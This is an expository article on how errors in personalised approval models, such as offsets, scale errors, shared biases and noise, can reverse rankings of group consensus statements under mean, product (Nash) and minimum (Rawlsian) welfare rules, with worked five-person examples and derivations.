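# How prediction errors in individual approval models distort welfare-based rankings of statements

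## How statements are ranked by predicted approval

Several research groups have built computer systems that help people who disagree find a text they can all accept. Each member of a group writes down their opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several statements on the group's behalf. Reading and rating every draft would take the members too long, so another model predicts how much each member would approve of each draft. A formula combines the predictions for each draft into a single score, and the system ranks the drafts by score and shows the top one.

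A person's approval of a statement is how much they actually endorse it, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An approval model (technically a personalised reward model) predicts this approval from the person's written opinion or past ratings. A welfare function then combines the predictions for each person into one score for the statement. Economists use welfare functions to turn the wellbeing of individuals into one figure for a whole society.

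No approval model predicts perfectly, and how an error in one person's predicted approval affects the ranking depends on the welfare function used to combine the predictions. The same error can leave the ranking unchanged under one function but change it under another.

### The original procedure

The method goes back to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into groups of four or five. Each round began with a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and each member had five minutes to type an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The team then put the opinions into the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter language model, which they had fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants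 had rated as well written, and the model produced 16 candidate statements. The team sometimes left one or two opinions out of the prompt without telling the group, so that the data would include candidates based on three, four or five opinions.

The approval model then took in the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and returned a number. A higher number meant that the member was more likely to agree. With five opinions and 16 candidates, the model made 80 predictions. A welfare function combined each candidate's five numbers into one, and the group received the candidate with the highest result. Members rated it on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", alongside statements from other versions of the system.

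Predicting approval saves participants time. The team allowed them about a minute to rate each statement, so rating 16 statements would have taken about 16 minutes per question. Ranking also seems to improve the statements the group sees. The team compared the full system with a version that showed the language model's statements without ranking them. On questions that had divided the group, the full system found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, against 31.9% without ranking. The confidence intervals for these figures overlap slightly, but in a regression on the individual ratings, agreement was also higher with the ranked statements (p = 0.011).

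The welfare function uses the approval model's scores, so it matters how the model learned to produce them. Each participant in the training rounds rated six statements. Bakker and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs and dropped those in which the two ratings differed by a point or less, which left 10,434 pairs. They then trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the person had rated higher. This teaches the model how one person's scores for different statements compare, but the training never compares one person's score with another's.

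A welfare function adds, multiplies or compares numbers that belong to different people, so its result is meaningful only if a 0.7 for one member stands for about as much approval as a 0.7 for another. Bakker and colleagues say they make this assumption "for simplicity". They do not explain how they turned the model's raw scores, which can be negative, into the positive numbers that some welfare functions need. Four years later, several members of the team called the assumption "questionable" in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), adding that participants could exploit it by overstating how much they like or dislike a statement. The successor system, the Habermas Machine, combines predicted rankings instead of predicted scores.

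### One formula, three rules

Bakker and colleagues took their welfare functions from a single family, which economists call isoelastic. If u₁ to uₙ are the approvals of the n members for one statement, the score of that statement is

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\qquad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1),$$

with the geometric mean filling the gap at α = 1. The parameter α is the degree of inequality aversion. (Some authors write ρ for 1 − α, as in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018), so that a small ρ means a strong aversion.) The family is less arbitrary than it looks. It follows from a short list of requirements, among them that the score rises when one member's approval rises and nobody else's falls, that it makes no difference which member holds which approval, and that a more equal spread counts as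 better when all else is the same.

When α = 0, both exponents are 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average. Ranking statements by this average is the mean rule, which philosophers would call utilitarian.

As α approaches 1, the formula turns into the geometric mean. Write ε for 1 − α. When ε is tiny, u raised to the power ε is close to 1 + ε ln u, so the average in the brackets is close to 1 + ε times the average of the logarithms. Raising this to the power 1/ε and letting ε go to zero leaves

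$$W_1=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln u_i\right)=\sqrt[n]{u_1u_2\cdots u_n}.$$

For a group of fixed size, the n-th root does not change the order of the statements, so they can be ranked by the product alone. This is called the product rule, or Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining.

When α grows without limit, only the lowest approval survives. Call it m, assume it is above zero, and take it out of the brackets:

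$$W_\alpha=m\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{m}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]^{-\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

Every fraction m/uᵢ is at most 1, and it equals 1 for the least approving member. The average in the brackets therefore stays between 1/n and 1 however large α becomes, while the exponent outside shrinks to zero, so the whole factor tends to 1 and W tends to m. Ranking by the lowest approval is called the minimum rule, also known as the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule.

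α also determines how much weight each person gets. A small rise in a person's approval counts in proportion to u^(−α), where u is their current approval. Under the mean rule, the rise counts the same for everyone. Under the product rule, it counts 19 times as much for a person at 0.05 as for a person at 0.95, and under the minimum rule it counts only for the least approving person.

The argument for the mean rule is that each member's approval is worth as much as any other's, so the group should have as much of it as possible. The minimum rule is based on a concern associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that a common statement should be tolerable to whoever likes it least. The product rule is motivated by the worry that modest gains for many can outweigh a heavy loss for one, but it avoids letting that one person determine the ranking alone.

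Recent work ranks statements by either mean approval or the approval of the worst-served person. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), language-model agents rate each candidate statement, and the one with the highest mean rating wins. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses the worst-served person. In place of approval, it measures how improbable a language model finds the consensus statement as a continuation of each person's opinion. The statement's score is the highest improbability in the group, and lower scores are better.

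### Three statements for five people

A small example shows how much the rules' rankings can differ even when every approval is known exactly. Five people consider three statements. Statement A is a cautious text that all five approve of at 0.60. Statement B gets 0.90 from four people and 0.50 from the fifth. Statement C gets 0.95 from four and 0.05 from the fifth. If the seven-point scale is spread evenly between 0 and 1, "neutral" is 0.50 and "somewhat agree" is 0.67, so the fifth person is indifferent to B and close to strongly disagreeing with C.

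| Statement | Fifth person | Each of the other four | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The mean rule gives the order B, C, A. It scores C nearly as high as B because four people's enthusiasm for C offsets one person's rejection. The product rule gives B, A, C because the single 0.05 lowers C's geometric mean below that of the lukewarm A. The minimum rule gives A, B, C, and the four people's enthusiasm does not affect the order.

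The order changes only twice between these three points, when A overtakes C at an α of about 0.79 and when it overtakes B at about 9.7. B stays ahead of C throughout. A group with inequality aversion α between 0.8 and 9 would rank these statements in the same order as the product rule, so the minimum looks like a rather extreme choice, at least for approvals like these.

### Reversals, and what counts as an error

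The mean rule puts C above A and the minimum rule puts A above C. Nobody has mispredicted anything there; the two rules value different things. A ranking reversal is something else: a pair of statements that the predictions order differently from the true approvals *under the same rule*. If u(s) stands for the true approvals of statement s and û(s) for the predicted ones, the pair s and t is reversed when

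$$W(u(s))>W(u(t))\quad\text{but}\quad W(\hat u(s))<W(\hat u(t)).$$

Suppose the approval model gets every prediction right except the fifth person's approval of C, which it puts at 0.40 instead of the true 0.05. Under the mean rule, C now scores 0.84 and passes B, so the group sees C. C's true mean is 0.77 and B's is 0.82, so the error lowers the group's mean approval by 0.05. Under the product rule, C rises past A to just below B's 0.80. B is still first, so a system that shows only the top statement shows the right one, though a prediction of 0.41 would have put C first. Under the minimum rule, C scores 0.40 and stays last, so the order doesn't change.

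The minimum rule is not necessarily the safest of the three, even when the error is smaller. If the model predicts 0.65 for the fifth person's approval of B, when the true value is 0.50, and gets everything else right, the minimum rule wrongly ranks B above A. The rankings under the mean and the product don't change. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to an error's effect, which also depends on whose approval was mispredicted, which statement it was for, and which rule is used.

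Whether a rule is right for a group is a separate question from whether the predictions are good enough for the rule to work as intended. Tessler and colleagues make much the same distinction between fair aggregation and fair ranking. Fair aggregation concerns how the system counts people's preferences once it has them, while fair ranking concerns whether the model represents those preferences faithfully and with equal accuracy for everyone, including people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.

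The right rule for combining individual utilities is disputed, and better predictions would not settle the dispute. The usual argument for adding them is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if the individuals and the group all choose rationally under uncertainty, and the group prefers whatever every individual prefers, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that one might accept this as an ideal and still do better in practice with other rules. Ordinary people do not all agree on a rule either, but one study found a strong preference for the product over the sum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) showed participants three proposals that would benefit three groups to different degrees and asked for the best compromise. When the proposal with the highest sum differed from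 the one with the highest product, participants strongly preferred the latter.

A British survey of 2,068 adults suggests a milder α. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked how much it matters to raise the life satisfaction of people who start from different levels, and estimated a median α of 0.48, about halfway between the mean and the product. With that value, the ranking in the example is B, C, A, the same as under the mean. The figure may not apply here, because life satisfaction matters more than approval of a paragraph about speed limits. Layard and Oparina also regard the choice of α as an ethical question with no scientific answer.

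The quality of the predictions is an empirical matter, and one can study it with the aggregation rule held fixed because the approval model scores each person separately. AI training more commonly pools the comparisons of many raters and fits one reward model to all of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model, given unlimited data and full flexibility, ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. That aggregation rule is built into the training, so it is easy to overlook and cannot be changed without retraining. With separate predictions, one applies the rule after making the predictions. Anyone who has the true approvals can apply the same rule to them, and every pair of statements that comes out in a different order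 is a reversal that the approval model caused.

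## Finding out what kind of errors the model makes

A simple formula helps to describe the pattern of an approval model's errors. If uᵢ(s) is person i's true approval of statement s, the model's prediction is

$$\hat u_i(s)=a_i+b_i\,u_i(s)+c(s)+e_i(s).$$

Here aᵢ is person i's offset, bᵢ is their scale, c(s) is an error on statement s that is the same for everyone, and eᵢ(s) is independent noise. In a perfect model, bᵢ would be 1 for everyone and the other three terms would be zero.

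An offset error raises or lowers all predictions for one person by the same amount. Rating habits are one cause. On Community Notes, where volunteers rate the helpfulness of notes attached to online posts, some raters are more positive than others. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes how the system's formula accounts for this by giving each rater their own constant. An approval model that learns from a generous rater's scores without such a constant will overstate how much that person endorses every statement.

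A scale error stretches or compresses all of one person's predictions by the same factor. Suppose one member writes 150 words of argument and another writes only that both sides have a point. The model has little evidence of which statements the second member would like, so its predictions for that person bunch together and their scale falls below 1. Someone who gives only the highest and lowest ratings can have a scale above 1.

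The standard example of a shared error is length bias, a tendency to score longer texts higher regardless of who is reading. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) cite it in *PAFO* as a distortion that affects a whole population of users. Good writing may have a similar effect. Bakker and colleagues warn that participants might use the quality of a statement as a proxy for agreeing with it. If so, the ratings used to train the model already contain the error. Their data suggest that participants at least partly distinguished quality from agreement. When the researchers left some members' opinions out of the prompt, those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. They rated its quality only 0.10 points lower than the others did, a difference that could be due to chance.

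Independent noise is the error that remains. It can come from a misread sentence, a hasty rating, or a statement that raises a point the person's written opinion doesn't cover. Some errors are neither fully shared nor independent, such as a misjudgement that affects only the members on one side of the issue. These correlated errors limit how much the mean rule gains from averaging over a group.

### Which errors cancel under which rule

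Under the mean rule, offsets drop out. If every scale is 1 and there is no other error, a statement's score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i+u_i(s)\bigr)=\bar a+\bar u(s),$$

where bars denote averages over the group. The average offset is the same for every statement, so it cannot change their order, even if every member has a different offset.

Scales drop out under the product rule, provided they are positive:

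$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}b_i\,u_i(s)=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}b_i\Bigr)\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i(s).$$

The first factor on the right is again the same for every statement. But under the mean rule, a person's scale works as a voting weight, so someone with a scale of 0.5 counts half as much as someone with a scale of 1.

The minimum rule withstands a different kind of error. Suppose the model distorts everybody's approval through the same increasing function f, so that a true approval of u becomes f(u). The least approving member is still the least approving member, and

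$$\min_i f\bigl(u_i(s)\bigr)=f\Bigl(\min_i u_i(s)\Bigr).$$

The order of the statements therefore stays the same, but a ranking by the mean can change. If the model squares every approval in the example of the five people, B's mean becomes 0.70 and C's becomes 0.72, so C wrongly comes first. Such distortions are hard to avoid, because someone has to choose the curve that turns the model's raw scores into positive numbers. This choice does not affect the ranking under the minimum rule as long as the curve rises and is the same for everyone.

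| Error | Mean rule | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of one person | Cancels | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |
| Same offset for everyone | Cancels | Cancels | Can reverse the order |
| Scale of one person | Changes that person's weight | Can reverse the order | Cancels |
| Same scale for everyone | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Same increasing distortion for everyone | Can reverse the order | Cancels | Can reverse the order, unless the distortion is a power such as u² |
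| Shared error on one statement | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |
| Independent noise | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |

Two cases from the five-person example show the difference between offset and scale errors. In the first, the model underestimates the approval of one of the four contented people by 0.20 on every statement. In the second, it predicts 0.4 times the fifth person's true approval of each statement. Each cell gives the scores of A, B and C in that order.

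| Predictions | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60, 0.82, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 |
| One of the four lowered by 0.20 | 0.56, 0.78, 0.73 | 0.55, 0.76, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 |
| Fifth person multiplied by 0.4 | 0.528, 0.760, 0.764 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.20, 0.02 |

The offset lowers every mean by 0.04 and doesn't change their order. Under the minimum rule, it reverses A and B, because the mispredicted member now appears to be the least satisfied with A, at 0.40, while B's minimum is still the fifth person's 0.50. This offset doesn't change the order under the product, but others can. If the model instead overestimates the fifth person's approval of every statement by 0.06, C passes A under the product, by 0.617 to 0.612.

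The scale error, by contrast, puts C narrowly above B under the mean, because the fifth person's objection to C now counts for less than half of what it should. Under the product rule, the error multiplies all three scores by the same factor, 0.83, so their order stays the same. The order under the minimum also stays the same, but again by luck, since multiplying the approvals of one of the other four people by 0.8 would give A a minimum of 0.48 and put it below B.

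Shared errors distort the rankings under all three rules. If the model underestimates everyone's approval of B by 0.06 because B is tersely written, B's mean falls to 0.76 and C ranks first under the mean. If the model instead underestimates everyone's approval of A by 0.12, A falls below B under the minimum and below C under the product.

### The link to interpersonal comparisons

Economists found the same pattern when they studied how to combine individual preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information that allows comparisons between people. Each welfare function requires a different kind of comparison. The mean requires the same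 unit for everyone, so that a gain of 0.1 counts equally for each person, but each person's scale can start anywhere. The minimum requires comparable levels, because it depends on who is worst off. The product does not require a common unit, but it requires a known zero for each person.

When an approval model's offsets or scales are unknown, a ranking system has the same problem as an economist who can't compare levels or units of welfare between people. In 1970, Amartya Sen considered the case where people's units are only roughly comparable, and accepted an ordering only if it held for every set of weights in the plausible range. The same test can be used here. Moving from B to C gives the four members 0.05 more each, or 0.20 in total, and the fifth person 0.45 less. The mean therefore favours B as long as the fifth person's scale, relative to that of the others, is above 0.20/0.45, or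 about 0.44. C stays above A as long as this relative scale is below about 2.5, and B stays above A up to a scale of 12. If the fifth person's relative scale is between 0.5 and 2, the whole mean ranking is correct whatever the exact value.

The product rule's ranking depends on where the rating scale puts its zero. The seven-point scale can run from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 7, and both numberings contain the same information. On the first, the product ranks A above C, by 0.60 to 0.53. On the second, A's geometric mean is 4.6 and C's is 4.8, so C ranks higher. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes because the second numbering adds the same offset to everyone's ratings. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) makes a related general point that even when both levels and differences are comparable between people, the available rules must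 ignore a range of distributional issues.

### What pairwise training cannot identify

Whether a model has these errors depends partly on how it learned. Bakker and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of statements that the same person had rated, using a standard loss function. If r(s) is the model's raw score for a person's preferred statement and r(t) its score for the other one, the loss on that pair is

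$$\log\Bigl(1+e^{-(r(s)-r(t))}\Bigr).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(s) − r(t), so adding a constant such as 5 to every score the model gives a person doesn't change it. The constant can differ between people, and even between questions for the same person, since the model reads a new opinion each time. A model that scores every statement near the top of the scale for someone therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that scores them all near the bottom with the same differences.

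This derivation from the loss function does not show how large the offsets are in practice. One network makes all the predictions, starting from the same pretrained weights for everyone, so large differences between people's offsets may be rare. Any offsets that do appear come from the network's starting point and how it reacts to different kinds of text, and more pairs of the same kind would not correct them. This is harmless under the mean rule, but under the minimum rule it means that the training data contain no information about which member is the least satisfied.

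Pairwise training sets the scale of a member's raw scores according to how predictable their choices are, which need not reflect how much they care. The loss treats the difference between two statements' scores as the logarithm of the odds that the member prefers one to the other. If the model predicts one member's choice with 95% confidence and another's with 73%, the gap between the two scores is about 2.9 for the first member and 1.0 for the second. The mean rule then gives the second member about a third of the first's weight. Turning ratings into pairs also discards intensity, because "strongly agree" against "strongly disagree" counts as one preference, just like "agree" against "neutral".

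Converting raw scores into positive numbers can change an error's type. If the system exponentiates each score, an added constant k becomes a factor of eᵏ, so an offset becomes a scale error, which the product rule cancels. However, the product of these exponentials ranks the statements in the same order as the average of the raw scores, so the system would in effect be using the mean rule.

The information problem is more severe when each person supplies only one comparison. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes two mathematical studies, both of which find that one comparison per annotator cannot reveal which of two responses an egalitarian objective should favour. For example, one population might be indifferent between two responses, while another is split evenly between people who love the first and people who love the second. Each response would win half of the comparisons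 in both populations, so the data would be identical even though an egalitarian rule should treat the populations differently.

The survey reports that, under "mild structural conditions", two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the distribution of preferences in the population and then optimise any welfare function. This is consistent with the derivation about offsets, because the studies assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. That formula has no separate constant for each person, so it fixes everyone's zero, which comparisons alone could not do. An approval model built on a large language model does not guarantee a fixed zero.

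### How noisy the ratings are

Some of the error is already in the participants' ratings before training. Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate every statement twice, the second time in a new random order, and measured how well each person's two sets of ratings agreed. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large discrepancies more than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In early batches the participants fell into two clusters, divided at a kappa of about 0.6, and the team excluded everyone below that value. This kept 1,028 of the 1,524 participants (67%) in the training data and 1,164 of 1,687 in the evaluation data.

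About a third of the people were filtered out as too inconsistent to learn from. The team treated low consistency as a sign of inattention, which is plausible for paid participants on a crowdsourcing platform, but some of them may have been undecided. The evaluation data went through the same filter, so the model's measured accuracy applies to people who answer consistently, whereas a deployed system also has to make predictions for undecided people.

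The filter also catches only noise, because repeat ratings cannot reveal an offset or a scale error. A participant who both times rates every statement one point lower than they feel gets a perfect κ, and so does one who consistently uses only the middle three points.

When turning the remaining ratings into pairs, the team removed all pairs a point or less apart. They had also tried dropping only exact ties, but removing the closer pairs as well made training faster and the model more accurate, even when the test pairs included one-point differences. Of the 10,434 training pairs, 6,639 came from the first round of data collection and 3,795 from the second, which is about ten for each participant who passed the filter. Ten pairs give little information about any individual, so the model has to rely on what people with similar opinions have in common.

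### Accuracy that differs between people

Relying on what people have in common is risky for anyone with unusual preferences. Zhao and colleagues studied this risk in models that score chatbot responses for individual users, using two populations of simulated users. The first, built from the Personal-LLM dataset, has 100 users, each with their own weighting of ten existing reward models. The minority is the 15% whose choices the other users share least. The second, built from the DSP dataset, has 500 users with five different tastes in style. A business style appeals to 25% of them, an academic style to 60%, and three minority styles to 5% each. Every user contributes 20 training pairs.

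The researchers then measured how often models picked the response that a user preferred. The table compares a standard model that gives everyone the same scores, two personalised models (GPO and P-RLHF), a version that gives minority users extra weight in training, and the researchers' own method, PAFO. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Personal-LLM: all | Majority | Minority | DSP: all | Majority | Minority |
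|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores for everyone | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 88.8 | 34.0 | 71.6 | 78.2 | 33.7 |
| P-RLHF | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| Extra weight for minority | 87.6 | 90.1 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 91.1 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

GPO is 80.6% accurate overall on Personal-LLM but only 34% accurate for minority users. Noise cannot explain an accuracy that far below chance, because it pulls accuracy towards 50%. The model systematically predicts the majority's preferences for these users. In the formula for predicted approval, they have a negative scale, which means that the more they like a text, the lower the model tends to rate it for them. No welfare function cancels that error, since the product rule is immune to scale errors only when the scales are positive.

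To reduce the gap, PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's score differences on that group's data. The final model can be used without knowing which group a user belongs to. A specialist alone is not a solution, because the one for minority users on DSP reached 82.7% for them but fell to 49.4% for the majority. Even with PAFO, minority users on Personal-LLM remain 16 points behind.

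These figures come from simulated users, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human audit. The Personal-LLM pairs are also easy, since each compares a user's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. The problem could be larger or smaller with real people and political statements. The experiment does show that a model can take in information about each user and still learn mostly from the majority, as GPO did.

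### Measuring the errors of each person

A pooled accuracy figure can hide a group of people whose approval is badly predicted, as GPO's results show. It also doesn't detect errors in the offset or scale of a person's scores. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two statements scores higher for the same person, so it stays the same when one person's scores are all shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive factor. A model could therefore order every pair correctly for every person and still get the ranking of statements by their minimum score across people wrong.

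To see these errors, one needs ratings that the model has not used. Each person rates some extra statements on the absolute scale, and the predictions for the same statements go next to the ratings. Suppose someone's true approvals of four statements are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and the model predicts 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65. The average error is only 0.05, and the model has all six pairs in the right order. The best-fitting straight line, though, is

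$$\hat u=0.375+0.35\,u.$$

This person has an offset of 0.375 and a scale of 0.35. The model's predictions are nearly right for statements the person moderately likes and far too high for those they dislike. The residuals are the distances between the predictions and the line, here at most 0.015. Their spread gives an estimate of the independent noise.

With ratings from many people, one can also draw a calibration curve by sorting all predictions by size, dividing them into bands, and plotting the average actual rating in each band. A bend in the curve points to a distortion shared by everyone. The individual lines are still needed, because one person's positive offset and another's negative offset can cancel out and make the curve look perfect. To find shared errors, one can average each statement's residuals over everyone who rated it and check whether these averages rise with length or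 with quality ratings. Bakker and colleagues made a cruder check of this sort by comparing their model with a rule that always picks the longest statement, and their model did better.

When people rate inconsistently, the fitted line comes out flatter than the true relationship, so a scale error can appear where none exists. Having people rate the same statements twice makes it possible to correct for this. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.7, the estimated scale is about 0.7 times its true value, and dividing by 0.7 corrects it.

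Small samples are the other difficulty. Zhao and colleagues report that the spread of accuracy between users, relative to the average, is 0.13 for PAFO on Personal-LLM. With only 20 test pairs per user, a spread of about 0.08 would arise by chance even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Much of the apparent inequality between users may therefore be sampling error, but the gap between the majority and minority averages is too large to explain this way.

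### Correcting offset and scale with anchor statements

The most direct remedy is to ask every member for absolute ratings of the same few anchor statements. The model predicts these ratings too, and a straight line fitted to each person's predicted and actual ratings gives that person's offset and scale. One then subtracts the offset from all of that person's predictions and divides by the scale. In the example with the four statements, this changes the prediction of 0.45 to 0.21 and that of 0.65 to 0.79, both close to the truth. Dividing by the scale also magnifies the noise, here by a factor of almost three.

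A few anchors estimate a person's offset more precisely than their scale. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.15. Five anchors then determine the person's average error to within about 0.07, which is less than the 0.10 that separates A from B under the minimum rule, but not by much. The uncertainty in the scale is about 0.22 if the person's approvals of the anchors have a standard deviation of 0.3, and it doubles if the spread is half as large. Anchors should therefore include statements the person will clearly accept and others they will clearly reject, since five lukewarm compromises would provide almost no information about scale.

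Bakker and colleagues' procedure contained a possible anchor. Before writing their opinions, participants rated a "position statement", the question turned into a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." Everyone in the group rated the same sentence on the same seven-point scale, and only about 5% of the ratings were neutral. One rating is enough for a rough estimate of the offset. Rating a second claim that takes the opposite position would also give some information about scale, and would take each participant perhaps a minute. Another option is to train the model to predict the absolute ratings as well as the pairwise choices. The team had collected those ratings, but converting them to pairs discarded the levels.

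Standardising the predictions, so that each person's least favourite statement gets 0 and their favourite gets 1, requires no extra ratings. This removes every offset and positive scale, but also real differences between people. Standardising the true approvals in the five-person example gives A a 0 from four people who approve of it at 0.60, because they like the other two statements better. B's minimum becomes 0.82, while A and C tie at 0. The minimum rule then puts B first, although A is the right answer and there are no prediction errors.

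A person who rates all the anchors low may be a severe rater in general, or may dislike all of them. In the first case the low ratings are an offset to remove, and in the second they are what the minimum rule is supposed to pick up. Clear labels leave less room for differences in rating habits. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, asked people how well a statement captured their view, with answers that included "well", "excellently" and "exceptionally". A label tied to an action, such as "I would sign this", would leave even less to interpretation. Even with clear labels, someone has to decide whether a habitually severe rater is entitled to be harder to please than the rest of the group.

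## Using the mean: how far errors average out

Anchor statements can remove much of a person's offset and scale error, but independent noise and shared errors remain. The effect of these remaining errors on the ranking depends on how much a statement's score changes with each person's prediction.

### How much one prediction counts

One formula gives this reaction for the whole family of welfare functions. Differentiating the score W with respect to one person's approval uᵢ gives

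$$\frac{\partial W_\alpha}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}-1}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{n}\,u_i^{-\alpha}.$$

The two factors of 1 − α cancel. The exponent on the large bracket equals α/(1 − α), so the bracket with its exponent is just W to the power α. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial W_\alpha}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W_\alpha}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

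Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, derive the same expression, with an extra weight for each person, to study how to share out scarce resources. A small error in the model's prediction for person i shifts the statement's score by about the error times this sensitivity.

Under the mean rule, α is 0 and everyone's sensitivity is 1/n, provided the model has everyone's scale right. Under the product rule, α is 1 and the sensitivity is W/(n·uᵢ), which grows as the person's approval falls. Under the minimum rule, α grows without limit and W approaches the lowest approval. For anyone above the lowest, W/uᵢ is then below 1, so (W/uᵢ)^α shrinks to zero, and the sensitivity does too. If only one person has the lowest approval, their (W/uᵢ)^α tends to n, which cancels the 1/n and leaves a sensitivity of 1.

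The table gives these sensitivities for the running example, with the geometric mean as the product rule's score.

| Statement and person | Approval | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, anyone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 for a fall, 0 for a rise |
| B, fifth person | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1 |
| B, each of the others | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C, fifth person | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.11 | 1 |
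| C, each of the others | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |

If the model overestimates the fifth person's approval of C by 0.01, the mean rises by 0.002, the minimum by 0.01 and the geometric mean by about 0.021. For statement A, all five people tie at 0.60, so underestimating any one person's approval lowers the minimum by the full error, while overestimating one person's approval doesn't change it.

The mean also has a worst-case guarantee. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that the error in a mean never exceeds the average size of the individual errors, or, therefore, the largest of them. If every prediction is within 0.10 of the truth, every mean is too, and no two statements more than 0.20 apart can switch order. A and B have means of 0.60 and 0.82, so they stay in order even if every error is as large as possible and in the worst direction.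 The error in the minimum can't exceed the largest individual error either, but a single wrong prediction can be enough to make it that large.

### Independent noise

In practice, errors in different directions partly cancel. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one prediction. If the errors for n people are independent, their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the variance of the mean is σ²/n and its standard error is

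$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

If σ = 0.15, a little less than one step on the seven-point scale, then with five people the standard error of each statement's mean is about 0.067. A ranking compares two statements, and both means contain noise, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times larger, about 0.095.

If the noise is roughly normal, the probability of a reversal depends on how many of these standard deviations separate the true means. A and B are 0.22 apart, or 2.3 standard deviations, so noise reverses them about 1% of the time. A and C are 0.17 apart, and noise reverses them about 4% of the time. B and C are only 0.05 apart, about half a standard deviation, and noise reverses them about 30% of the time. Averaging over five people therefore makes reversals unlikely only for the two pairs with wide gaps. Reducing the risk for B and C to 5% would take about 50 people, assuming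 the same share of them feel the way the fifth person does.

Close pairs matter in a system that ranks 16 candidates, because several good ones may have nearly the same mean, and the score of the top-ranked one is more likely to be too high than too low. Under the mean rule, however, reversing two close statements lowers mean approval only slightly. Showing C instead of B lowers it by 0.05, although the entire loss is in the fifth person's approval.

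### Errors that the whole group shares

The square-root law requires the errors to be independent. Suppose instead that the errors for any two people on the same statement have a correlation of ρ. The sum now has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing by n² gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean error})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

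The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so the standard error never falls below σ√ρ.

It can be easier to think of this as a loss of people. A group of n with correlated errors has the same standard error as a smaller group with independent ones, whose size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

This effective group size can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.21, for instance, the ceiling is just under five people.

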